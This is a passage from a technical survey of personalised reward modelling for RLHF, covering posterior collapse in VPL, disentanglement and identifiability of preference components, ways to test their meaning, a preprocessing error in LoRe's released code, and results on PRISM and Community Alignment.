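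The spread of q also shows how uncertain the model is about a user. Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose questions, and so needed fewer answers in simulated robot tasks. They tested VPL on three simulated robot environments and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. In the language tasks, they report that VPL predicted rewards 10–25% more accurately than earlier methods.

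### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail through posterior collapse, a known problem in variational autoencoders, the family of models on which it is based. If the decoder doesn't use z, the encoder can output the prior for every user, which reduces the KL term to zero without making predictions worse. Because z is then noise, the decoder can't improve its predictions by using it, and every user gets the same reward.

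The training loss does not reveal the problem, because it keeps falling as the decoder learns the preferences that users share, and the vanishing KL term lowers it further. The final loss looks like that of a working model trained on noisy labels.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in VPL on UF-P-4, a dataset built from UltraFeedback. Each simulated user in the dataset follows GPT-4's ratings for one of four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. Kim and Kim say this happens because long, noisy texts are hard to compress into one vector, which makes z unreliable early in training, and because the decoder can already predict many choices from the prompt and the responses.

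Weakening the KL penalty did not help. On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at κ = 0.00003 and at a tenth and a hundredth of that value. On UF-P-2, which has only the helpfulness and honesty users, it collapsed at the smallest value but not at the middle one. The penalty is tiny at all three settings, so it can't simply be outweighing a large gain from z.

They used three checks:

- **Active units.** Count the coordinates of μ that vary noticeably between users. If none do, the encoder has collapsed.
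- **Swapped answers.** Exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons and run the encoder again. A collapsed encoder gives the same output. In a working one, μ changed sign while the variance stayed about the same.
- **Random latents.** Replace the user's z with a random draw from the prior. If the probability of the user's choices doesn't fall, the decoder is ignoring z.

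The first two checks examine only the encoder. On UF-P-2, about 90% of VPL's coordinates were active at the middle value of κ, yet VPL predicted choices no better than a single reward, so the encoder's output varied between users without improving the predictions. Only the third check, or a comparison of held-out accuracy with that of a single reward, can detect this.

### Training with swapped users

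The second check is also the basis of Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). For each user, SPL creates an imaginary opposite by swapping all their choices, then adds the loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variances, a prime marks the opposite user and η balances the two parts. The loss is lowest when μ′ points exactly opposite to μ and ℓ′ points the same way as ℓ. An encoder that gives everyone the same non-zero μ can't satisfy it.

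SPL also passes z through a series of invertible transformations, so that its distribution need not be normal. The encoder produces extra outputs for the user and for the opposite user. Half the difference between these outputs controls how the transformations shift z, and half their sum controls how the transformations stretch it. Finally, the decoder learns to rely more on z for users whose preferences are clear and less for others.

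Averaged over three runs at the middle value of κ, the results were:

| Dataset and model | Single reward | VPL | SPL | Active units, VPL | Active units, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

SPL did not collapse at any tested value of κ, and it added less than 2% to the training time on UF-P-4. It gained four to five points with four user types but only about one point with two, where VPL's encoder had not collapsed.

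The swap loss uses a cosine, which ignores length, so μ can have the right sign and still be close to zero. It also separates each user only from a hypothetical user with opposite preferences, while real users usually differ far less than that. For example, someone who values helpfulness and someone who values honesty agree on many pairs, and the swap loss does not push their vectors apart.

Kim and Kim also cite 2025 work by Nam and colleagues, who question whether one vector can hold a user's textual preferences and instead train a model to write summaries of users. Factor models avoid part of the problem of collapse, because their reward has no large network that could learn to bypass the weights. But too large a penalty on the deviations in RBD would have the same effect as collapse, since every user would get the population's reward.

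### Using the combined reward

The easiest use of a personal reward is reranking, in which a language model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. With fixed directions, each response needs only one score per direction, and these scores can be reused for every user. Lee and colleagues tested reranking on summaries that people had rated. Choosing with equal weights won 61.4% of comparisons, where random choice would win 50%. Adapting the weights to one example lowered this to 60.0%, and adapting them to 16 examples raised it to 63.5%.

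*REAR* (2026) starts from a preference that the user states in words. Without retraining the model, it gives each candidate one score for how well it answers the question and another for how well it respects the preference.

Reranking can only pick from what the model has already written. Decoding-time guidance uses the reward while the response is being generated, to favour continuations that are likely to score well. Many such methods aim for

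π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/c),

where π₀ is the original model and c sets the strength of the guidance. PReF uses guidance of this general kind, so one language model can serve all users without changes to its parameters.

The scale of the reward now matters, although it did not affect reranking. With c = 1, guidance multiplies the odds of a response over its rival by 2.7 if its reward is higher by 1. If shrinkage towards zero halves the user's weights, the factor is only 1.6. Shrinkage therefore also weakens the guidance for people who have answered few questions.

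Differences in reward scale matter more when a developer trains one policy for many users, because users with larger rewards can dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues limited this by training a classifier on pairs and using its bounded output to rescale the rewards. Their policy takes the user's vector z as an input, so it can serve a new user with a new vector and no further training.

A separate policy for each user is rarely practical. In their robot experiments, Kim and colleagues trained one policy per cluster of users. These policies satisfied the simulated users better than policies trained for each user, whose rewards were learned from too few noisy labels. Clustering also limits how many policies a developer must check before release. For powered medical exoskeletons, US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden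 if every patient had their own policy.

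## Testing whether a component has one stable meaning

A fitted component can predict choices well without measuring anything a person could name. A component is coherent if it tracks one describable property across prompts. People who know only the description should then be able to predict which of two new responses the component scores higher. Components are disentangled if changing one property of a response changes only one component's score, which a developer can check by editing responses. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) use much the same working definition of disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

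A component can pass one test and fail the other. If two components both rise only with response length, each is coherent, but they are not disentangled, because lengthening a response raises both. A component that rises with detail on programming questions and with jokes on all other questions is not coherent, even if no other component responds to detail or jokes.

### Attributes that travel together

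Longer answers are often more detailed, so a component that blends length and detail fits most comparisons about as well as one that measures detail alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out how much such a correlation hides. Let a user's reward be

αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are two attributes of a response and α is between 0 and 1. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the differences between two responses in these attributes. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the user always chooses the response with the higher reward.

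If δ₁ and δ₂ have the same sign, one response is better on both attributes and the user picks it whatever α is. Only pairs on which the attributes conflict carry information about α. Their share is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which falls from 50% at ρ = 0 to 14% at ρ = 0.9. Suppose the true α is 0.25 and a fitted model has 0.75, so that it swaps the importance of the two attributes. At ρ = 0 the model gets 30% of choices wrong. At ρ = 0.9 it gets only 7% wrong, although it has the user's priorities backwards.

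Unlimited data would still reveal α at any ρ below 1, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat correlation between the attributes as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability. But in a Bradley–Terry model with small reward differences, measuring the gap between the two attributes' weights to a given precision takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many comparisons as it would without the correlation, which is 2.5 times as many at ρ = 0.6 and 10 times as many at ρ = 0.9.

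The test used UltraFeedback and its ratings for truthfulness (z₁) and instruction-following (z₂), with α = 0.25. Each reward model was trained on 15,000 comparisons without the ratings.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs with a conflict, in theory | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
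| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation in training, so the gap between the last two columns overstates the damage from correlation. The fall within the last column, from 64.5% to 57.8%, is a better measure. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would see a fall of less than two points. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between the two attributes is 0.63.

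Users' aims can also be correlated with their prompts. Using HH-RLHF, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated labellers who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models they tried scored below 55% on the other type. A component that looks like helpfulness on ordinary requests may therefore measure something else on harmful ones, so a test of coherence needs both kinds of request.

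### Why a good fit is not evidence

Held-out accuracy can't show which components are disentangled either. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove that maximum likelihood gives the same predictions from two sets of features if one is an invertible linear mixture of the other. This generalizes the factor model's ambiguity.

Locatello and colleagues prove a stronger result for methods that use only the responses. If there are at least two true factors, and they are independent and have a probability density, then infinitely many invertible transformations leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Such methods cannot distinguish the original factors from the transformed ones, so the representation they learn cannot be disentangled with respect to both.

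For example, suppose detail and humour are independent standard normal variables. The coordinates (detail + humour)/√2 and (detail − humour)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, and a model that first undoes this rotation generates exactly the same responses. Adding a joke changes both of the new coordinates. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

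The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier result that independent component analysis finds unique directions, because that method allows only linear mixing and the conversion is non-linear. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement always depends on some such assumption about the model and the data, and that researchers should state it.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, such as shape and colour. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Including the strength of the objective's penalty raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. None of the measures they could compute without knowing the factors reliably identified the runs with high disentanglement scores.

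### What extra information can fix

One way around the theorem is to observe an additional variable for each example. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses an auxiliary variable, such as the time of a recording, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones. For responses, the variable could be the prompt's topic. Suppose detail and humour both have variance 1 on one topic, but on another topic detail has variance 4 and humour still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates from the example are still independent on the first topic, but their correlation on the second is 0.6. Requiring independence on every topic therefore rules out that rotation.

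*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that a model is not identifiable if its prior doesn't depend on an auxiliary variable. The identifiability guarantees require the factors' distributions to change enough with that variable. They also assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that they don't specify how much data is enough in practice.

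Lachapelle and colleagues use sparsity instead. Their theorem covers many prediction tasks that each depend on only a few of the factors, and each user's choices can be treated as one task. The theorem requires that, for every factor, the users who ignore it together care about all the other factors. The earlier example with three directions, in which different users ignore different ones, meets this condition. The condition fails if some users care about factors 1 and 2 and the rest care only about factor 3. Nobody who ignores factor 1 then cares about factor 2, so those two factors can stay mixed. Users who care about the same factors must also weight them in varied proportions. The factors may be correlated, and in tests on images the sparse method still worked under strong correlations that badly hurt independent component analysis.

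The third route is to intervene by changing one factor directly. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that perfect interventions identify the factors up to order and scale, while imperfect ones may leave small groups of factors mixed. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), when there are two factors, one perfect intervention on each is enough, even if nobody records which factor was changed. For text, an intervention means generating two responses that differ in one attribute, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend for future preference data. It is difficult to change one attribute of a text without changing others, so the result for imperfect interventions is probably the relevant one.

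### What the debiasing theorems guarantee

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies such results to reward models, aiming to separate the factors behind people's real preferences from spurious ones such as length.

Their first theorem requires a measured proxy for the spurious attribute, such as word count. It assumes that the text is an invertible function of the latent factors and that the proxy has a rich enough influence on the spurious ones. The factors that are independent of the proxy are then identifiable as a group but not individually, so the method might recover the sum and difference of accuracy and clarity instead of each one separately.

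The data this theorem requires are available, because ordinary comparison data include the responses and counting words is easy. The difficulty is that the theorem defines every factor that depends on the stand-in as spurious. If longer answers are more often accurate, the method treats accuracy as spurious too.

The second theorem needs no stand-in. Each labeller's reward is a linear function of some of the factors, plus noise, and the theorem identifies the group of factors that all labellers use. If one labeller uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, it recovers the space of factors 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues interpret this group as the real preferences by assuming that every labeller cares about every genuine factor and that no spurious factor influences them all. But a factor that only some users care about, such as humour, falls outside the group, and such factors are the most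 interesting ones for research on how users differ.

The theorem uses each labeller's noisy numerical reward for a response, whereas ordinary comparisons record only binary choices. Comparisons linked to individual labellers might support a similar result, since exact choice probabilities determine reward differences, but comparisons pooled across labellers could not. The theorem also needs at least as many labellers with linearly independent rewards as there are factors.

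The experiments cover only the case with a known stand-in. In one, the training data linked positive shoe reviews to colour and negative ones to size. When this link was weaker or broken in the test data, the lowest accuracy was 60% for the new method and 31% for an ordinary reward model. A reward model that used all the new method's latent factors, including the spurious ones, reached 55%, so most of this gain came from the new representation and not from separating out the spurious factors. The separation did reduce a measure of reliance on the spurious concept from 0.42 to 0.15.

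*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the embedding into a relevant and an irrelevant block, and uses an adversary to remove information about the reward from the irrelevant one. Both methods can make a reward model more robust, but neither produces components that a developer could name individually.

### Refitting and matching

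The easiest test is to fit the model again and check whether the same components return, ignoring their order and sign. One way to match components between the two fits is to score the same held-out pairs with both, correlate every component of one fit with every component of the other, and choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total absolute correlation.

Refitting from another random seed tests only the optimiser. PCA has no random seed and passes automatically. Refitting on other comparisons is harder, and refitting on other users is harder still. Eldagla and colleagues did all three with the population direction of RBD, the part of the reward that all users share:

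| What changed between fits | Cosine between the directions |
|---|---|
| Random seed, after 1,500 training steps | 0.82 |
| Random seed, after 10,000 training steps | 0.9999 |
| Split into training and test data | 0.865 |
| Users, in two halves with nobody in common | 0.372 |
| Dataset, PRISM or Community Alignment | 0.033 |

The first row shows the effect of stopping training too early. Test accuracy was already 68.0%, compared with 68.1% after 10,000 steps, so it could not be used to detect that the direction still depended on the seed. The third row probably overstates how stable the direction is. If each split trains on a random 60% of the data, as in the main set-up, two training sets share about 60% of their examples.

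Two directions can have a low cosine and still behave similarly. The directions from the two halves of users gave scores with a correlation of 0.92, and each half's direction predicted the other half's choices about as well as their own. For example, suppose embedding differences have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The reward vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 0.92, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. A developer should report both the cosine and the score correlation. Between the two halves of users, the ranking of responses was stable even though the vector changed, so any label that depends on the vector's exact direction is in doubt.

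### Comparing with random rotations

Stable components may still be an arbitrary choice of axes. One test is to transform the components so that their scores on real responses are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotate them at random many times. The rotated axes predict choices equally well, so any evidence that the original axes are meaningful should be stronger than the same evidence for the rotated ones. If people can name six of eight fitted components but can usually name six after a rotation too, the names are evidence about the space the components span, not about the original axes. The test applies to reward directions but not to user types, which can't be freely rotated in this way.

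Without such a comparison, a component's similarity to a named concept is weak evidence of what the component means. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of axes can give a single column of V any cosine with a concept, but the fitted space limits the range. For example, if the concept vector has a cosine of 0.3 with its projection onto that space, the column's cosine with the concept can be anything from −0.3 to 0.3.

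### Editing one attribute

An edit tests disentanglement directly. Rewrite many responses to change one attribute, and record how far each component's score moves, in units of its standard deviation across ordinary responses. The results might look like this:

| Edit | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add detail | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Make the wording more polite | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Add a joke | 0.1 | 0.8 |

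Each edit moves only one component, so the two components are disentangled with respect to the three attributes. Component 2 responds to both politeness and jokes, so it is coherent only if one description, such as warmth, covers both. The averages should also be similar across separate groups of prompts. A component that rises by 1.6 on half the prompts and not at all on the other half does not have a single meaning, even though its average rise is 0.8.

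Editing one property of a response can change others. Adding detail makes a response longer, for example, so the developer also needs an edit that adds length without detail for comparison. A model that makes the edits leaves traces of its own style, and having it rewrite the original response neutrally can help measure them. Raters who don't know the purpose of an edit can check whether it changed anything else.

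The table is more informative than a single disentanglement score, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that different metrics don't always give consistent results. The edits are still needed even with a proof of identifiability, since a model can be identifiable and still describe the effects of interventions incorrectly, as an example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows.

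### Naming a component and predicting its choices

Researchers can test a component's coherence by showing one group of people pairs of responses on which its scores differ widely, and asking them to describe what the higher-scoring responses have in common. A second group then sees only the description and new pairs from other prompts, and predicts which response in each pair scores higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and would rarely exceed 60% accuracy over 100 independent predictions.

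The new pairs should include moderate score differences, because a description may fit only the extremes. They should also include pairs whose two responses are the same length, and the second group should test rival descriptions. If "longer" predicts the scores as well as "more detailed" does, the test hasn't shown that the component measures detail. Finding one description that fits is not enough, since the same PCA head was best on humour and tied for best on user-friendliness.

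### Labels from cosine similarity

Naming a component takes less work if we compare it with concept vectors like those behind the planted users. Each concept vector is the average difference in embedding between responses with a lot of some concept and responses with a little of it. The component takes the name of the concept whose vector has the largest cosine with it. This is close to the editing test, because v·c is the average change in the component's score between the two kinds of response. But the cosine divides this average by the lengths of both vectors, and it doesn't show how much the change varies between prompts.

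Eldagla and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make vectors for eleven concepts. Seven of them had a larger cosine with the population direction than chance would explain, although the largest was only 0.077. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random directions have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03 with any given vector, so a tiny cosine can be statistically significant. These seven results were probably not an artefact of the embedding, because no concept stood out when the researchers swapped chosen and rejected responses at random and refitted the model.

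They then made six of the concepts with two different language models, using identical prompts:

| Concept | Cosine with the population direction | Cosine between the two models' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.758 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.775 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.831 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.930 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.248 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | 0.953 |

The mean agreement is 0.667, or 0.85 if the concept of repetition is excluded. The two vectors for repetition point in partly opposite directions. Too few examples can't explain this, because when Eldagla and colleagues split one model's pairs for a concept in half, the two halves agreed at 0.85 to 0.99. Both models' texts about repetition also looked correct on inspection.

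A disagreement this large matters because the cosines with the population direction are so small. If a component has a cosine of 0.06 with one model's version of a concept, and the two models' versions have a cosine of 0.667 with each other, the component's cosine with the second version could be anywhere from −0.70 to 0.78. If the differences between the models are unrelated to the component, that cosine will usually be between about 0.02 and 0.06. Those values are close enough to the chance range that the choice of model could determine whether a label appears. With the second model's vectors, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity was no longer significant.

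The eleven concepts also overlap heavily, so seven significant concepts do not amount to seven separate findings. Eldagla and colleagues measure the overlap with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. Two vectors at right angles have an effective rank of 2, and two with a cosine of 0.98 have one of 1.36. The eleven concept vectors have an effective rank of only 3.48, and the five that concern quality only 1.54. The vectors for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so a component that resembles one will resemble the other, and small errors can decide which name it gets.

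A small cosine doesn't prove that a component ignores a concept either. On Community Alignment, the population direction has a cosine of only 0.055 with the pretrained reward head, but their scores correlate at 0.75. Lists of sparse autoencoder features can mislead in the same way, since these two directions share only two of their top 50 features. Correlating a component's scores with people's ratings of the concept on real responses avoids the problem.

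Eldagla and colleagues recommend either reporting which model wrote the concept texts or averaging the vectors from several models. Averaging works for formatting, where the vectors nearly agree. For repetition, the vectors conflict, and averaging them would hide the conflict and produce a vector with a cosine of 0.61 to each. A developer should drop a concept whose vectors conflict and treat the remaining labels as guesses to check by editing responses.

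## Testing whether the components predict individual preferences

A component that people can name is useful for personalisation only if a user's weight on it helps to predict that user's choices. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues score a user's held-out comparisons with three rewards: one fitted to that user, one fitted to the whole population, and one fitted to another user picked at random. Some hypothetical results show why all three are needed:

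| User's own reward | Population's reward | Another user's reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 60% | The user's own reward captures individual preferences |
| 64% | 66% | 60% | It captures some, but its errors outweigh them |
| 70% | 65% | 70% | It fits better for reasons unrelated to the individual |
| 66% | 66% | 66% | No detectable individual preferences |

If a paper reports only the first two columns, readers can't distinguish the first row from the third. The third row can occur when the personalised model is larger or better tuned than the single reward model it is compared with.

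The other user should have made about as many training comparisons, since a reward fitted to less data would do worse anyway. The two users should also ask about similar topics, or the rewards should be tested on prompts that both users have answered. Otherwise, if someone mostly asks about religion, their own reward may predict their choices better simply because it was fitted to comparisons about religion.

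### Planted, simulated and real users

With simulated users, researchers can test whether a method recovers known preferences, but not whether real people have such preferences. The simulated users are also often designed in a way that suits the method. For example, LoRe's came from the benchmark *PersonalLLM* (2024), which builds each user's reward in the form that a factor model assumes.

A language model can also simulate a user from a written profile. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared such simulated users with the people they represented. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chat models and rank them, then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and asked it to rank the same conversations. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, its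 accuracy fell to 32%.

The simulated rankings matched human rankings much better when averaged over everyone. The strengths they implied for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from human rankings. But when GPT-4o judged the human conversations, it ranked a model trained on pooled preferences above a personalised one, although people had narrowly preferred the personalised one. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to find large differences between methods, but not to measure the effect of personalisation.

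### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), is unusual in recording both what people say they want and how they rate actual answers. Each of the 1,500 participants was asked to hold six conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, about 46 per person.

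The number of comparisons depends on how researchers derive them from these ratings. *PEBS* has about 19 per participant, whereas Bose and colleagues used fewer than eight. Participants wrote their own messages, so two people rarely judged the same answers. At later turns, both answers come from the same model, so they tend to be alike, and participants gave them more similar scores.

Community Alignment has more data per person and more overlap between annotators. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. The 15,000 participants often cited for the dataset took part in a separate survey in the same paper.

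That survey led Zhang and colleagues to collect new data. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. A set of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues argue that PRISM's answers are too alike to reveal how people's values differ, and they built Community Alignment by prompting for diverse values.

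The survey also found that people within each country varied widely in the values they preferred. Some of that variation is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with about seven concerning each of the two main value dimensions. Scores based on so few choices would vary between people even if everyone had the same preferences.

### What the personal terms add

Eldagla and colleagues ran the three-way comparison on planted users and on both datasets. For 37% of distinct pairs, one planted user preferred A and another preferred B. In one run, the results on held-out prompts were:

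| Reward | Accuracy on planted users |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48.0% |
| Population's reward | 52.2% |
| Another user's reward | 57.7% |
| User's own reward | 91.1% |
| True reward | 100% |

A user's own reward outperformed another user's by 33 points in this run and by 40 points on average over four runs. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

The Community Alignment experiment used 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 comparisons each. RBD's population direction predicted held-out choices about three points more accurately than the pretrained reward model did. Removing every user's personal deviation changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between runs. The result was similar with one direction and with 20.

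The penalty on the deviations could have caused this, but Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and the personal terms never helped. They also did not help the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. At the selected strength, users' fitted rewards were so close to the population's that they had to score about the same, which also makes the zero advantage over another user's reward less informative.

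The test would probably have detected a large benefit. If the personal terms change a share q of predictions and are right on a share h of those, accuracy rises by q(2h − 1). For example, if they changed 10% of predictions and were right on 60% of those, accuracy would rise by two points. With about 9,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of that gain would be roughly 0.3 points, or somewhat more because comparisons from the same user are related. The test could still miss a small minority. If 1% of users wanted the exact opposite of what the population's reward favours, reversing all their predictions would add only about 0.3 points.

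Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the directions to 140 of the annotators and adapted them to the other 60. The pretrained reward model predicted 63.8% of those 60 annotators' choices.

| Answers from each new user | Population's reward | Adapted reward | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
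| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss after five answers is about the same size as its margin of error over three runs, so it is weak evidence that adaptation does harm. But adaptation didn't improve accuracy at any of the four sizes.

Good predictions on planted users didn't mean that RBD had recovered each user's own preferences. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each fitted reward was closer to that user's true reward than to any other user's. It was for only about half of the users, though that is far better than chance. A fitted reward can still predict well if it is closest to the reward of someone with similar tastes, so it would be a mistake to read the fitted weights as a profile of the person.

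### How strong a signal the method can find

To check that the method could detect individual preferences if they existed, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial ones to PRISM. They picked a direction in embedding space and removed each response pair's existing difference along it. They then added an artificial difference so that half the users preferred the response with more of that direction and half preferred the one with less. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy was 54% without the added preferences and 83% with them. On the data with the added preferences, a user's own reward scored 88% and a single reward for everyone scored 57%.

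The added signal was very strong, though, at half the median length of an embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented difference typically has a component 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so the signal was about 32 times that size. The only other non-zero strength reported was eight times stronger. The test shows that RBD would have detected an overwhelming split between users, but finding the weakest signal it can detect would require testing weaker ones.

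Adding the signal directly to the embeddings also assumes that embeddings can represent what divides users. The reward model used in all the experiments, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, may have discarded features on which people disagree during its training. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this model and two datasets, and that their results do not rule out individual preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

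### The error in LoRe's released code

The preprocessing error that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's code was that it stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the reward model with added brackets and quotation marks, and a reward could separate them from the chosen ones without using their content. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model, after Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and dropped 151 turns that had no rejected response.

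The 98% comes from running the released code. Bose and colleagues instead reported 71.0% for LoRe on PRISM and 62.5% for a single pooled reward. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to this error, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues but no published correction. It is unclear how the error produced 71.0%, because the pooled reward was fitted to the same embeddings and could have used the brackets just as easily.

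One published result does fit a formatting error. LoRe scored 71.0% both on users it was trained on and on new users with about four comparisons each, while no other method exceeded 61.0% on the new users. Individual preferences are hard to learn from four comparisons, but a formatting difference would carry over to new users because it is the same for everyone.

Another user's reward would also have scored about 98% on the faulty data, so the three-way comparison would have shown that the accuracy didn't come from individual preferences. A related check is to reassign comparisons to users at random and repeat the whole procedure, including tuning. Any gain from personalisation that remains can't come from stable individual preferences. If people ask about different topics, comparisons should be reassigned within topics, because otherwise the check also removes differences between topics.

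A developer can find formatting errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the raw records before preprocessing. The swap removes information about preferences from the labels, so accuracy should fall to 50%. With LoRe's code, it would stay near 98%, because the code would add the brackets to whichever response is labeled rejected. Swapping the labels after computing the embeddings would not reveal the error, because the brackets would then appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

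The split between training and test data also matters. When a participant rates four answers to one message, the best answer can appear in three comparisons. If those comparisons are divided between training and test data, a model can do well by memorising which answer won. Eldagla and colleagues put all comparisons from a turn in the same set, and for the planted users they held out entire prompts. They also wrote one pool of responses for all planted users. If each user had judged only responses written for them, a single reward could have learned to detect which response matched its intended user.

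### Gains reported on real users

Pooled rewards give similar results on PRISM in several studies, although the splits differ:

| Source | Pooled reward | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Linear reward on an 8B model | 62.5% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | RBD's population direction, 8B model | 63.3% |
| *P-GenRM* | Fine-tuned 8B model | 63.3% |
| *P-GenRM* | Fine-tuned 70B model | 63.4% |
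| *PEBS* | Fine-tuned 7B model | 64.0% |

In *P-GenRM* (2026), going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, so model size does not seem to limit accuracy. A personalised method that scores 65% on PRISM may have learned something about individuals, or may just have a slightly better shared reward.

LoRe's lead over the pooled reward on Reddit summaries shrank with more training data. The comparisons came from 40 annotators, half of them new to the model. With 100 training comparisons per user, LoRe scored 65.6% and the pooled reward 60.0%. With 150, the scores were 66.5% and 63.7%, so the gap halved. Some of LoRe's lead at 100 comparisons may therefore reflect a pooled reward that had too little data or was poorly regularised. On Community Alignment, RBD beat LoRe by six points with no contribution from its personal terms, a larger gap than LoRe's lead over the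 pooled reward on Reddit. It is unclear whether the formatting error affected the Reddit results.

Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the previous best method on the same Reddit data by 1.7% for users in the training set and by 36% for new users. When Bose and colleagues ran PAL on the Reddit data, it beat the pooled reward by 4.5 points with 100 comparisons per user and by 0.4 with 150. On PRISM, it scored two points below the pooled reward for new users, though the formatting error may have affected that result too.

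Other methods write down what a user seems to want. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model explain a user's past choices, builds a persona from the explanations, and gives the persona to a model that judges new responses. This raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 4.4%. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic users to infer a new person's reward from a few labels, and report that this carries over to real users. Testing each user with another person's persona or labels would show how much of either gain comes from individual preferences. MiCRo's tests can't show this because they grouped comparisons by attribute, not by person.

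The best evidence from real users comes from the returning PRISM participants. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model, one received a description of the participant in its prompt, and one was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences. The fourth personalised the DPO model by giving each user their own weights on a shared set of vectors, as in a factor model.

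| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating relative to the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

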